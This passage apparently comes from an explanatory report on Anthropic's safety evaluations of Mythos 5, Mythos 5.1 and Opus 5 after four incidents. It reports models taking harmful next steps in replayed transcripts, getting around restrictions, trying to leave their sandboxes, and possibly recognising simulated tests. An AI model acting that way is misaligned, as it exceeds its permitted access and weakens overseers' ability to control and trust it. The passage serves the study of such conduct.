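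Transcripts of the real incidents avoid part of the problem, because the outputs in them came from the actual internet. Anthropic gave newer models these transcripts up to a decisive moment and recorded whether they took the next harmful step. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 itself held back 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 100%. On the research model's transcript, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time, but Opus 5 almost never did. Mythos 5.1 therefore looks better on both transcripts, while Opus 5's good conduct depends on the situation. Each model took only one turn, following actions that another model had chosen, so these rates don't predict what it would do over a whole task.

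Anthropic has doubts about the simulated results. Another AI model runs the scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably inflates the rates of bad behaviour. Messages supposedly from people can read as if a language model wrote them, so the tested model may correctly conclude that it is in a simulation. Anthropic also doesn't know how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions occur together in real work. It trusts the finding that Mythos 5 was the worst of its models in these tests, but not the exact order of the others.

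Outside investigators may be able to settle some of this. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks to investigate the four incidents, and AISI is also giving METR the transcripts of its own incident.

The improvement is less obvious in ordinary work, which is harder for a model to mistake for a test. When Anthropic's staff used the two models, Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions about as often as Mythos 5, though Anthropic gave only an upper limit for each rate, which could hide a sizeable difference. In the simulated engineering tasks, Opus 5 tried to leave its sandbox only a quarter as often as Mythos 5, but the figures from real work don't confirm a gap of that size.
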